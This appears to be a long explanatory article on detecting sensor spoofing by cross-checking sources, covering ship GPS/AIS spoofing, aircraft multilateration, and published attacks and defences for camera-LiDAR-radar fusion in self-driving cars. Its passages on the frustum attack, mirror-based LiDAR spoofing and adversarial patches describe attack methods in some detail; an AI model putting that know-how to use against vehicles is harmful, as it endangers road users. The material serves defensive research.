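A GPS spoofer affects every receiver within range, while a captain who lies falsifies only one ship's position, so investigators can tell the two apart by checking what nearby ships broadcast. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) applied this idea without radar, using AIS data collected from over 367,000 ships between November 2024 and February 2025.

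The Georgia Tech researchers first looked for impossible movements. A Kalman filter predicted each ship's next position, and the program flagged any report that was more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots or put the ship on land. The program recorded an episode if it flagged at least 70% of the reports in half an hour. It found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships.

The program then drew a line between each ship's last normal position before an episode and its first normal position afterwards. It marked a possible zone of interference where lines from several ships crossed close together. It set aside ships that had problems alone. If such a ship kept its identity number but changed its name, call sign or flag, the program marked the number as possibly shared by two ships.

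This produced 31 zones of possible spoofing. The researchers found outside evidence of spoofing for 13, such as incident reports, and judged nine more to be spoofing from the pattern of movement alone. They considered the other nine only suggestive. As a control, they ran the program on 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, and it flagged no more than 1% of ships in any of them. A typical zone included ships from 30 flag states, so it is unlikely that their captains coordinated to report false positions.

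Near Gaza, the reported positions of dozens of ships jumped to the same airport in Jordan, often during heavy fighting. In the Red Sea, ships appeared to follow a straight line that matched, to five decimal places of latitude, the false track of the container ship *MSC Antonia* before it ran aground there in May 2025. The other ships' tracks dated from January, so the danger was visible in public broadcasts months before the accident.

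Near Vladivostok, the sanctioned oil tanker *Hyperion* reported positions on land while other ships on the same route reported normal ones, so the tanker was probably falsifying its own position. Raymaker and colleagues explain that a crew might do this instead of switching off the transponder because insurers and ports treat a gap in transmissions as a warning sign, and a false track keeps the record continuous.

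The evidence is weakest for places with no history of spoofing. On 31 December 2024, almost 200 ships in the Gulf of Mexico appeared to jump north–south or east–west, some across thousands of kilometres. The same jumps appeared in separate US government data, so a fault in the commercial feed is unlikely. But only 13 ships met the stricter half-hour test, and the researchers found no outside report of spoofing. Radar could show only where the ships really were. Establishing the cause would take a recording of the GPS signals or accounts from the crews.

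The method also misses any false track that stays within 5 kilometres of the prediction. A radar image could expose such a track, but only if a satellite happened to be overhead.

### Looking more often, and measuring the ship

One Sentinel-1 satellite, the European type that supplied the global survey's images, repeats its coverage every 12 days. The median episode in the Georgia Tech study lasted 40 minutes, so one pass every 12 days would have about a 1 in 430 chance of coinciding with an episode of that length. Skylight receives Sentinel-1 images about five hours after the satellite takes them, by which time a ship travelling at 12 knots may be 110 kilometres away. It also uses sensors that pass over every 12 hours and detect ships' lights, but their pixels are 750 metres wide and moonlit clouds can look like ships.

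Other satellites detect the radio signals that ships emit, including those from ships with AIS switched off. According to *Pairing AIS with RF* (Grimm, Jongman and colleagues, 2026), commercial systems can revisit an area about every three hours and locate a transmitter to within about a kilometre in good conditions. Like radar, they usually can't identify the ship.

Grimm and colleagues tested ways to match these detections to AIS tracks. They had no access to commercial data, so they simulated detections by adding random errors to the AIS positions of cargo ships. When a detection had several candidate tracks, choosing the nearest one in space and time was right 90% of the time. Their more elaborate statistical model, which considered the whole track, was right 86% of the time. Real detections would probably be harder to match, because the researchers removed tracks with long gaps and ignored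 the ship's movement between the AIS message and the detection.

Images can show a ship's size as well as its location, which helps to check its identity. In the global survey, the typical error in estimated length was 22 metres. Estimates that accurate can reveal a 300-metre tanker using the identity of a 100-metre cargo ship, but not one using the identity of another tanker of similar size. The check can also give the wrong result if the declared length is wrong, as Paolo and colleagues found in some AIS records.

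A ship's size can also help show whether it is breaking the rules by not broadcasting. International rules require AIS on all passenger ships, and on other ships with a gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) of at least 300 on international voyages or 500 otherwise. Paltrinieri, Diecidue and colleagues (2026), in *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets*, trained a program to estimate tonnage from radar images.

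The program's average error in length was 7.6% on sharp images but 18% on images with 10-metre pixels. On the coarser images, the average error in tonnage was 58%, compared with 14% when the program received the ship's true length and width. Tonnage measures volume, so small errors in a ship's dimensions grow. A ship that looks 18% too large in every dimension appears to have 64% more volume. With a 58% error, a ship of 300 gross tonnage could be estimated at 126 or 474, so the estimate is of little use near the legal threshold.

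### Checking an aircraft by the arrival time of its signal

Aircraft often fly within range of several ground stations, which can check their broadcasts without waiting for a satellite. Each station can record when a message arrives, and radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond. If an aircraft claims to be 30 kilometres from one station and 60 kilometres from another, its message should reach the second station 100 microseconds after the first. If the gap is only 20 microseconds, the transmitter is just 6 kilometres farther from the second station, and the claimed position is false.

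Two stations can disprove a claim but can't locate the transmitter, because many places are 6 kilometres farther from one station than from the other. Each extra station adds another time difference and rules out more places. Four stations are usually enough to calculate a position in three dimensions with this method, which is called multilateration. The stations need closely synchronised clocks, since an error of one microsecond changes the calculated difference in distance by 300 metres.

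The method tests where the message came from, so it can expose both a forger on the ground who invents an aircraft and a real aircraft with a spoofed GPS receiver. A forger away from the claimed position would have to send each station a separate, precisely timed signal to pass the test. But an aircraft that broadcasts its true position under another aircraft's identity would pass.

Jansen, Schäfer and colleagues (2018) built Crowd-GPS-Sec, which detects GPS spoofing using signal arrival times from a volunteer network of receivers. In tests with real air traffic data and simulations, it detected attacks in less than two seconds and located the spoofer to within about 150 metres after 15 minutes of monitoring. Raymaker and colleagues point out that such a system needs a dense network of receivers, which does not exist at sea.

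## Checking what a vehicle's camera sees against its laser and radar

A self-driving car can't rely on pedestrians or parked vans to broadcast their positions, so it has to find them with its own sensors. Many designs use cameras, LiDAR and radar. A camera records colour and texture in fine detail, which helps software tell a cyclist from a signpost, but a single camera doesn't measure distance. A LiDAR sends out infrared laser pulses and times their echoes. Each echo gives the three-dimensional position of one point, and a full scan produces a cloud of these points, without colour. Radar does much the same with radio waves. It also measures speed and works in fog and rain, but it locates objects less precisely.

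These sensors rely on different physics, so engineers often expect the others to expose an attack on one of them, but few have tested this. Khan, Islam and Hasan surveyed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception in their *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a common title for surveys in computer security). They found that papers often recommend combining sensors without checking that it stops the attack. A different *SoK*, by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, lists 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, only four of which researchers had tried on a system that combines sensors.

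### Matching boxes in the image

In late fusion, the camera's software draws a rectangle around each object in the image, and the LiDAR's software draws a 3D box around each object. To compare them, the car uses the known positions of the two sensors to project the LiDAR's box onto the image as a rectangle. It then divides the area the two rectangles share by the total area they cover. This ratio, called the intersection over union, is 1 for identical rectangles and 0 for rectangles that don't overlap. The car accepts the match if the ratio exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5.

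Suppose an object *w* metres wide and *d* metres away appears 1,000 × *w*/*d* pixels wide in the image, and its height scales the same way. A real car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, 20 metres ahead, covers 90 by 75 pixels. The table shows what happens if the LiDAR reports a car of the same size in the same direction but at another distance. It ignores the car's length and assumes the camera is level with the car's roof, so the smaller rectangle always lies inside the larger one.

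| Distance that the LiDAR reports | Size in the image (pixels) | Intersection over union | Match at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 m | 129 × 107 | 0.49 | No |
| 15 m | 120 × 100 | 0.56 | Yes |
| 20 m (correct) | 90 × 75 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 28 m | 64 × 54 | 0.51 | Yes |
| 40 m | 45 × 38 | 0.25 | No |

A car that is actually 20 metres away can therefore appear anywhere from about 14 to 28 metres away and still match. The range is limited only because the example fixes the car's size. A box twice as wide and twice as high at 40 metres would cover the same pixels as the real car, because an image shows only the ratio of size to distance. The vehicle doing the check would need a separate rule to reject a saloon 3.6 metres wide.

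Some systems search all the LiDAR points that fall inside the camera's rectangle when projected onto the image, instead of comparing boxes. These points lie in a pyramid-shaped region, or frustum, that widens with distance from the camera. A point 80 metres away in this region fits the image as well as one at 20 metres.

### False points behind a real car

In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested LiDAR spoofing against systems that combine camera and LiDAR data, using recorded drives from the public KITTI dataset. They assumed an attacker who can't affect the camera and doesn't know what software the car runs, but can add up to 200 false points to each LiDAR scan by answering the sensor's pulses with forged echoes.

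When the researchers put a false car on an empty stretch of road, three of the camera-LiDAR systems generally accepted it less than 5% of the time, because the camera showed nothing there. A fourth, EPNET, was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack. Detectors that used only LiDAR often accepted a false car close ahead.

The results changed when the researchers put the false points in line with a real car. In one scene, a car 25 metres away had produced 238 genuine points. The researchers scattered 20 false ones about 7 metres behind it, and the system reported a single car at the false position. The camera's genuine rectangle fitted both sets of points. By the formula behind the table, a car moved from 25 to 32 metres still has an overlap of 0.61. A driver following that car would be in danger because the software would overestimate the room to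 stop.

Hallyburton and colleagues call this a frustum attack. They simulated it more than 75 million times on seven systems, varying the number of false points and their distance. For nearly every real car between 15 and 60 metres away, at least one combination produced a false detection, although one system did better between 40 and 60 metres. Against most systems, the attack needed fewer than 20 points on average. At 35 metres, it could also hide about half of the real cars from every system except EPNET. In a simulator, the eighth system, Baidu Apollo, made an emergency stop for a false object placed in front of a real car.

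The nearly 100% figure is an upper bound, because it counts a car as vulnerable if any of the combinations worked, and an attacker on the road wouldn't know which one to use. But randomly scattered points worked about as well as points copied from the outline of a real car, so the attacker doesn't need great precision.

### Why checks on the laser data missed it

Several defences test whether a LiDAR object is physically possible. One of them, CARLO, looks for laser pulses that seem to have passed through the object, since pulses can't travel through a solid car. It catches a false car on an empty road because pulses reach the road behind it, but it misses a false car behind a real one because the real car blocks the pulses first. Against the four camera-LiDAR systems tested, at least 99.7% of the frustum attacks that succeeded without CARLO still succeeded with it running.

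Another defence, Shadow-Catcher, examines the empty region that an object should leave behind it in the LiDAR data. It failed to stop between 58% and 91% of the attacks on the same four systems. It also rejected between 64% and 97% of the genuine objects, so a car could hardly use it. Hallyburton and colleagues had to rebuild these defences because no source code was available, and their version of Shadow-Catcher performed worse than the original paper reported. They say this is partly because the original test used the objects' true positions, which a real car doesn't have.

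CARLO also gives attackers a new way to hide real cars. False points behind a real car can make it look as though laser pulses had passed through it, and CARLO then deletes the car as a ghost. With up to 200 randomly scattered points, this removed real cars 50 metres away in more than 40% of attempts. A plausibility check that slows the vehicle down when something looks wrong would be harder to abuse than one that deletes objects.

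A third defence, LIFE, compares the LiDAR with a pair of cameras. Hallyburton and colleagues didn't run it against the frustum attack, but they explain why LIFE should fail to detect the attack. One of its tests checks for a LiDAR point at each feature found in the camera images. The real car's points satisfy this test, and the test doesn't examine the extra points. LIFE's developers had reported that it can't detect false points behind or very near a real object.

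A check in the opposite direction might do better, because two cameras can measure distance. In the earlier example, if the cameras are half a metre apart, a car at 20 metres shifts by 25 pixels between the two images and a car at 28 metres by 18. Radar could also help because it measures distance directly, but none of the eight systems used it. An attacker can forge radar signals too, but would have to make the radar's error agree with the LiDAR's. The *SoK* by Zhang, Luo and colleagues describes transmitters that create false radar objects or shift real ones, and passive tags that can create or hide objects without transmitting.

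Cars usually track each object over several scans with a Kalman filter, which rejects a detection that is too far from the object's predicted position. Hallyburton and colleagues evaded this check by moving the false points gradually. In a simulated junction, they added false points ten times in two seconds, and the filter accepted eight of the resulting detections. It then predicted a collision just over a second away. In a motorway scene, five additions in one second made the car in front seem to speed up. Adaptive cruise control would then accelerate towards a car that was no farther away than before. A slow drift in forged GPS positions defeats a navigation filter in the same way.

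### Attacks that falsify several sensors

The frustum attack falsifies one sensor's data and relies on a real car to produce matching data in the other. An attacker can also make an object that misleads both sensors. Cao and colleagues (2021) designed objects whose shape causes the camera's and LiDAR's networks to miss them, so a car could drive into an object that neither network detects. Zhu and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to radar, and the *SoK* by Khan, Islam and Hasan describes the resulting objects as interfering with all three sensors at once.

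The different physics of the sensors gives little protection here, because all the readings come from the same object. The attacker doesn't have to synchronise anything either. The hard part is designing the object. Hallyburton and colleagues point out that the method of Cao and colleagues requires access to the car's own networks, or to close copies of them.

The attacker's remaining option is to forge each sensor's signal separately and make the forgeries agree. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated an attacker who uses an infrared laser to project a picture to the camera and sends the LiDAR false points at the same location. They pasted a car into 200 KITTI scenes and a pedestrian into another 200, each 20 to 40 metres ahead, and added a matching cluster of LiDAR points. The detector reported the false object in 342 of the 400 scenes (85.5%), with rates of 88% for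 cars and 83% for pedestrians. Its average confidence in the false pedestrians was 0.56, not far above the 0.5 that counted as a success.

It is unclear how much the camera image contributed to this result. The detector, PointPillars, was designed to use LiDAR points alone, and Hallyburton and colleagues tested it that way. Khan and Hasan describe a pipeline that adds image features to each LiDAR point before PointPillars processes it, but they report no run without those features. PointPillars might have accepted most of the 342 objects from the LiDAR points alone, in which case the study would show little about fusion.

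Four runs on the same scenes would show whether agreement between the sensors is what deceives the system: the points alone, the picture alone, both in the same place, and both in different places. If it is, the attack should succeed much more often in the third run than in the others. The false objects also came from KITTI's training scenes, so a detector trained on KITTI may already have seen them.

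Nobody built the projector or the LiDAR spoofer for this study. In their *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan list what would make the physical attack hard:

- Car cameras have filters that block most infrared light, so the projector would need far more power.
- The beam weakens and its pattern blurs with distance, but too much light saturates the camera's pixels.
- The two forgeries would have to line up to within roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds, or the car's own movement would separate them.

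The 85.5% therefore estimates how often this detector accepts a well-made forgery, and leaves open how often an attacker could produce one.

### Spoofing a LiDAR on a moving car

Early laser spoofing was too weak to create a fake obstacle without further work. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), researchers recorded false points in indoor experiments and fed them to Apollo's software, which detected no obstacle. They could reliably inject about 60 points per scan, far fewer than a real car returns from 7 metres away, and the points covered a much narrower angle. Later work raised the number to 200.

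Hallyburton and colleagues tested their attack physically with a spoofer behind a target car. They could move the false points nearer or farther at will, including when the target car moved. But the spoofer and the victim's LiDAR both stayed still, and they acknowledge that a serious attack would have to track and aim at a moving victim. At 100 kilometres an hour, the victim's car would travel 2.8 metres during a tenth-of-a-second LiDAR scan, while the spoofer's laser would have to keep hitting a small sensor on the car's roof.

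Published attack distances need similar care. The *SoK* on attacks against robotic vehicles gives a maximum of about 100 metres, but this is a limit set by the LiDAR's usual range rather than a result from a road test.

Timing matters even more than aim. Light takes 6.7 nanoseconds to travel one metre out and back, so a forged echo that arrives 67 nanoseconds late puts the point 10 metres too far away. To place a point accurately, a spoofer must predict when the LiDAR will fire. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) compares nine LiDAR models. The three oldest don't vary the timing of their pulses at random, but five of the six newer ones do. The oldest, from 2016, is the VLP-16 that Hallyburton and colleagues attacked.

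Some newer LiDARs also mark their pulses with a recognisable fingerprint so that they can ignore pulses from other sources. The *SoK* by Zhang, Luo and colleagues reports that researchers have since attacked newer models as well, but that it remains difficult to create a false object within 5 metres of a modern sensor. It considers a false moving car at medium range, as in the junction scene, more feasible. The victim's software predicts the false car's path and brakes to avoid a collision, so the attacker doesn't need to place anything close by.

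Mirrors avoid the timing problem because they return the LiDAR's own pulses. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) tested this outdoors on a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. A pulse that hits a mirror bounces on to another object and comes back by the same route. The LiDAR calculates the object's position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so it places the object behind the mirror. If the mirror is 10 metres away and the object is 5 metres from the mirror, the false object appears 15 metres away.

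A mirror set at another angle can deflect LiDAR pulses away from a traffic cone, so the cone disappears from the data. The mirrors used in the tests cost about $60, and the false obstacles they created caused emergency braking. Random pulse timing and fingerprints don't prevent this, because the pulses are the LiDAR's own. A camera may not help much either, because a flat mirror also reflects visible light. The camera could see the same object in the same false place unless the software recognises the mirror.

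### Checking how an object moves

A forged object may not move the way real objects do. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) describes a program that predicts from earlier scans which objects the next scan should contain, then compares the prediction with what the LiDAR detects. The program detected false cars with a success rate of 98% and a recall of 91%, and processed 41 scans a second, about four times as many as a typical LiDAR produces. The researchers left smaller objects, such as pedestrians, for later work. A false car that appears from nowhere is easy to catch this way, but one that starts at a real car's position and drifts away, as in the motorway scene, should be harder.

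*That Person Moves Like A Car* introduces PercepGuard, which checks whether the camera software's label for an object matches how the object moves. If something labelled a pedestrian moves through the image like a car, the label is probably wrong. A neural network predicts the object's type using only the size and movement of the rectangle around it over several frames, and PercepGuard raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the label. It can also take account of the vehicle's own speed, which makes it harder for an attacker to fake a plausible track. Man and colleagues report that PercepGuard detected 99% of adaptive attacks, with a false alarm rate of 5%.

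Other researchers got worse results. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested PercepGuard on 147 sequences in which an attack made the software mistake cars for pedestrians, and measured an F1 score of 0.781. The rates PercepGuard's developers reported would give about 0.97 on a test with equal numbers of attacked and normal sequences. The researchers were comparing PercepGuard with their own defence and had to construct the sequences themselves, so differences in the test may explain part of the gap.

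PercepGuard did far worse against attacks that don't change an object's label. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), Lou and colleagues placed objects around a parked car that slightly shifted the box the LiDAR's software drew around it. The victim vehicle's software predicted that the parked car was about to move, and the vehicle braked hard. PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 simulated scenes of this attack. The parked car still looked like a car and appeared to move like one, so its label and motion did not contradict each other.

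*FlyTrap* (2025) attacked systems that follow a target by camera, making them close in on the target. PercepGuard detected one version of the attack 2.8% of the time on average, below its 5% false alarm rate in normal use. If both rates applied to the same system, an alarm would be 0.56 times as likely during an attack as in normal use, so it would be weak evidence that there was no attack. The researchers had to adapt PercepGuard to a tracker it wasn't designed for, but trying other alarm thresholds didn't help.

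These failures occur because PercepGuard takes both the label and the movement from the same detector, so an attacker who controls the rectangles controls much of the evidence on both sides of the comparison. A separate sensor gives the attacker more to falsify. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) looks for contradictions in sensor data across space and time. According to *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, 2026), it compares GPS, LiDAR, cameras and motion sensors. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies consistency reasoning to camera images. Yu, Li and colleagues tested the method on recorded data and in real drives, and report that it resists adaptive attacks.

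### Asking other vehicles

The frustum attack works because the camera and the LiDAR look at the road from almost the same place. A second vehicle sees the road from another angle. If that vehicle is 10 metres to one side of the victim and faces the same way, a real car 20 metres ahead of the victim is 27 degrees off the second vehicle's straight-ahead direction, and a false one at 28 metres is only 20 degrees off. The second vehicle's camera could easily tell these apart.

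The victim then has to trust what the other vehicle reports. Connected cars typically broadcast their position, speed and braking ten times a second and sign each message digitally. As Medam points out, a signature proves which device sent a message but not that the message is true. A hacked car with valid credentials can announce an emergency stop that never happened. Medam proposes checking such messages against the receiving car's own sensors and passing doubtful ones to a roadside computer that can compare reports from several vehicles. Medam allows the car 10 milliseconds to decide and the roadside computer 50, but reports no experiments.

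*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) tested a more detailed comparison, in which vehicles share maps of occupied and free areas. The method raises an alarm if one vehicle reports a car in an area that another can see is empty. It detected an earlier attack in every frame, because that attack added dozens of false objects at once and a single conflict was enough to raise the alarm. It caught only about 30% of the individual false objects, since many were too far away for the shared maps to cover.

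A careful attacker can also forge its own map so that it doesn't conflict with the others. The researchers therefore use map comparison only to screen maps before merging them, and rely on further checks against the detected objects. Forging the map doesn't change what honest vehicles can see, so the attacker is least likely to be caught if it places a false object where no honest vehicle has a view.

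## Neural networks that merge several sensors internally

Matching a camera's boxes against a LiDAR's requires a separate set from each sensor, but many newer detectors output only one combined set. They convert the camera image and the LiDAR points into lists of numbers called features, then merge the features inside a neural network. This is a form of early fusion. Designers prefer it because it detects objects more accurately, and many also expected the extra sensor to protect against attacks. Whether it does depends on what the network learned in training.

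### What training rewards

Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs match the labels on a large set of recorded examples. In nearly all of these recordings, the sensors work properly and record the same scene, so a network can perform well by adding up the evidence from both. Detecting contradictions between them barely improves its performance in training, because the examples contain hardly any.

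The network may not learn to use both sensors well. Training favours whichever changes reduce the error fastest, so the modality (kind of data) that is easiest to learn from tends to dominate. *Modality Competition* (2022) proves mathematically how this can happen. For each class of object, the random starting weights give one modality a small lead. The network then learns that modality's features quickly and barely learns the other's. Engineers can try to correct this by adjusting how fast each modality's part of the network learns, but *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) cites a later proof that this adjustment alone can't fully remove the imbalance.

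### How a false score wins

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, analysed a common design in which the network's last step is a weighted sum. Suppose such a network looks for a pedestrian ahead. The camera's features produce a score that is positive if they suggest a pedestrian and negative if they suggest an empty road. The LiDAR's features produce a second score of the same kind. The network has learned to rely mainly on the camera, so it calculates

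total = 3 × camera score + LiDAR score

and reports a pedestrian if the total is above zero.

| Situation | Camera score | LiDAR score | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, both sensors sound | 2 | 2 | 8 | Pedestrian |
| Pedestrian, camera image altered | −1 | 2 | −1 | No pedestrian |
| Empty road, weak evidence from both | −0.25 | −0.25 | −1 | No pedestrian |

In the second row, the LiDAR detects the pedestrian as clearly as before, but the false camera score outweighs the LiDAR score. The total is the same as in the third row, where the sensors agree, so it doesn't show that they disagree here, as with the fire alarm that added its two readings. Comparing the two scores before adding them would expose the attack, but training did not teach the network to do this.

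The weights also affect which sensor is easier to attack. To hide the pedestrian, an attacker must lower the camera score by about 2.7 or the LiDAR score by 8. The difficulty also depends on how sensitive each score is to small input changes. If the same small change moves the camera score twice as far as the LiDAR score, attacking the camera takes a change only about one-sixth as large. Altering both inputs would then give the attacker almost no advantage over altering the camera input alone.

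Yang, Wei and colleagues observed this kind of imbalance in a network that classified videos by their pictures and sound. Altering the sound did more damage than altering the pictures, after ordinary training and after three kinds of robustness training. They propose strengthening the less reliable modality and then adjusting the weights. Balanced weights make an attack harder but don't prevent it. If the pedestrian network gave both scores a weight of 2, a camera score below −2 would still hide the pedestrian.

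### Attacks through the camera alone

The first tests on driving networks assumed an attacker with full access to the network. In *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) attacked AVOD, an open-source camera-LiDAR detector, using KITTI's recorded drives. They made small changes to the image and left the LiDAR data alone. AVOD then missed 94% of the vehicles and 97% of the pedestrians and cyclists it had previously detected. They also made it report a nonexistent vehicle in 89% of attempts, even though AVOD ignored places with no LiDAR points.

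These results are surprising because AVOD relied mainly on its LiDAR. Park and colleagues tested this by pairing images with LiDAR scans from 600 scenes, which gave 360,000 mostly mismatched pairs. AVOD still found 91% of the objects in the LiDAR scan when the image showed a different street. Images designed to change the result usually did, even though ordinary mismatched images rarely had an effect. One explanation is that the camera had a small weight in the weighted sum, but an attacker could change its score by a large amount. AVOD also kept drawing boxes when its inputs came from different places, which suggests that it did not check whether they agreed.

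*Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi et al., 2023) extended the attack to six newer camera-LiDAR networks, using printable patches optimised for each network. With a patch on the target object, the networks' average confidence in that object fell from 0.728 to 0.156. Detection of other objects barely changed, so the rest of the output gave no sign of an attack. In a camera-only network, the same kind of attack lowered the confidence from 0.955 to 0.095. If the two kinds of network are comparable, the LiDAR provided only slight protection.

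A patch on the road made two of the six networks miss objects near it, and their overall detection scores fell from 0.824 to 0.353 and from 0.886 to 0.553. The same kind of patch changed the other four networks' scores by less than 2%. Both vulnerable networks merge the sensors' features on a shared overhead map, but that alone doesn't prove the map caused the weakness.

Cheng and colleagues also photographed pedestrians with and without a real patch in the scene, then replaced the front camera images in 30 recorded frames with these photographs. The patch lowered the average confidence from 0.672 to 0.217. The LiDAR data still came from the original recordings, so the experiment did not test a complete vehicle.

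### Blurred cameras and false radar

More recent work suggests that an attacker needs neither access to the network nor a carefully designed image. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five camera-radar networks on recorded drives. Two detect objects, and three estimate how far away each part of the image is. The researchers simulated eight kinds of blur and distortion in the front camera image and three kinds of error in the radar data, altering one sensor at a time.

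The table compares the networks' results under the strongest setting of each of four alterations with their results on unaltered data. The detection score is mean average precision, which rises when a network finds more real objects and falls when it reports false ones.

| Alteration | Fall in detection score | Size of distance error |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical motion blur in the camera image | 25% | 2.2 to 5.1 times normal |
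| Radar distances wrong by 200% | 4–8% | 1.13 to 1.21 times normal |
| 70% of radar points removed | 3% | 1.02 to 1.04 times normal |
| False radar points added (50% of the original number) | 2–7% | 1.01 to 1.02 times normal |

Even moderate blur caused much of this damage. The mildest vertical blur lowered one detector's score by 20% and multiplied one network's distance error by 3.5.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues attribute the difference between the sensors to how the networks use radar. Detectors commonly propose objects from the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that fit those proposals. This removes many false radar points, but there is no equivalent check of the camera image against the radar. The networks therefore tolerate radar errors partly because they use radar so little. If removing 70% of the radar points lowers the detection score by only 3%, the radar is unlikely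 to correct a serious camera error.

The study reports no camera-only networks for comparison, so it doesn't show how much damage the radar prevented. Blur also destroys information, so even a network that weighted its sensors perfectly would lose some accuracy. A blurred image and a wrong radar distance can't be compared on a common scale, so part of the difference may come from the settings the researchers chose.

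The researchers suggest that future networks estimate distances from each sensor separately and compare the gap between the estimates with the sensors' uncertainties, much as a navigation filter tests a satellite position fix. A prediction from earlier frames could then help determine which sensor should get less weight. They have not tested this design.

### Training a network to find the odd one out

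An earlier design does include a comparison inside the network, and its developers did test it. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, began with ordinary networks that merge three modalities. They found that altering any one of the three could ruin the result, even though the other two were correct. Their defence works in four steps:

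1. The original network's feature extractors process each modality separately. Their weights stay fixed.
2. An "odd-one-out" network receives all three sets of features and outputs four probabilities: one for each modality having been altered, and one for no alteration.
3. Four small networks merge the features. Three of them each leave out a different modality, and the fourth uses all three.
4. The system adds up the four merged results, weighting each by the matching probability.

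If the odd-one-out network gives a 95% probability that the camera image has been altered, the result that excludes the camera gets 95% of the weight.

To train the new parts, a program searches for the small change to each modality that most degrades the performance of the current version of the whole system. The new parts learn to identify the altered modality and still give the right answer. No one has to label the altered modality by hand, because the program made the change itself.

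The researchers tested the defence on three tasks: recognising actions in kitchen videos, detecting objects in street scenes, and judging whether a film reviewer's opinion was positive or negative. The ranges in the table cover attacks on each of the three modalities in turn.

| Task | Ordinary network, no attack | Ordinary network, one modality altered | With the defence, no attack | With the defence, one modality altered |
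|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions (accuracy) | 30.2% | 0% | 31.4% | 16.8–22.1% |
| Cars (average precision) | 93.5% | 1.6–14.3% | 90.6% | 85.1–89.8% |
| Reviewers' opinions (accuracy) | 79.8% | 39.5–56.9% | 82.0% | 66.1–73.2% |

Guessing would give 50% on the reviews, so the ordinary network did worse than chance under the strongest attack. The defence also beat earlier methods of robust fusion on every task, by up to 25 points on kitchen actions, 48 on street scenes and 7 on reviews. The researchers designed the attacks with full knowledge of the system, including the defence.

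On unaltered data, the system lost only 1.6 to 3.0 points on street scenes, depending on the type of object, and nothing on the other tasks. Retraining a whole network on altered images can reduce performance more and protect less against attacks. When Park and colleagues did this with AVOD, its accuracy on normal images fell, and their attack still hid 63% of the vehicles.

The defence works best when the modalities contain much of the same information. The odd-one-out network gave the right answer 94–98% of the time on street scenes, but only 67–89% on kitchen videos, where the sound and pictures have less in common. The street scenes had three closely related inputs: a camera image, a depth map from LiDAR and a depth map calculated from a pair of camera images. Two of these depend on cameras, so a patch on a real car could alter both. The experiments avoided this problem because the researchers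 altered each input separately by computer.

Yang, Lin and colleagues left attacks on several modalities at once for later work. Their odd-one-out network has no output to indicate that two modalities have been altered. If an attacker altered two of the three so that they agreed with each other, the network would probably exclude the unaltered one, as a majority vote would.

### What a certificate guarantees

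Tests like these measure a defence only against the attacks that researchers tried, and stronger attacks have later broken most defences of this kind. A certified defence can instead prove mathematically that, for a particular input, no alteration within a stated limit will change the answer. The answer may still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the answer is both correct and guaranteed not to change.

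*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a certified defence for networks that merge modalities. In one test, the network had to recognise a speaker's emotion from 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames, which are tiny slices of sound. MMCert picks 5 video frames and 1,000 audio frames at random and classifies the emotion from those alone. It does this 100 times and takes the most common answer.

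An altered frame can affect a vote only if the random sample includes it. If an attacker alters eight frames of each kind, about 61% of possible samples contain none of them, so the attacker can change at most 39% of the votes. Moving a vote from the leading answer to the runner-up reduces the lead by two votes, so a lead of more than 78 percentage points is safe whatever the attacker does to those frames.

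With this limit, MMCert guaranteed correct answers for more than 40% of the test clips, while a method designed for a single modality guaranteed none. With ten altered frames of each kind, MMCert's certified accuracy fell to zero, because the lead would have to exceed 93 points and even 100 identical votes are too few to establish that with the required confidence. Eight audio frames are only about one in 10,000, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who adds faint noise to the whole clip.

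MMCert's certificate covers changes to both modalities at once. Separate certificates for each modality would not give the same guarantee. In the pedestrian example, the network tolerates a fall of 2.6 in the camera score if the LiDAR score is unchanged, and 7.9 in the LiDAR score if the camera score is unchanged. But if the camera score falls by 2 and the LiDAR score by 3, the total drops from 8 to −1, although each change is within its own limit.

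In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed a joint certificate, which guarantees a model's result against limited changes to a picture and its text together. They tested it on a safety filter, using hateful memes whose picture and text each seem harmless alone. Their method adds random noise to both, runs the filter on 10,000 noisy copies and calculates the most an attacker could change the result. If the attacker could add one word fragment to the text, the joint certificate covered picture changes only 6% smaller than those covered by a certificate for the picture alone. With five or more added fragments, it covered almost nothing.

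The joint certificate also has practical drawbacks. The noise makes the filter less accurate on unaltered memes, and the full calculation takes about 500 seconds per meme on a high-end AI chip. The researchers also counted a meme as unsafe if the filter would flag more than about 1 in 22,000 noisy copies. This low threshold makes guarantees easier to obtain but false alarms more likely.

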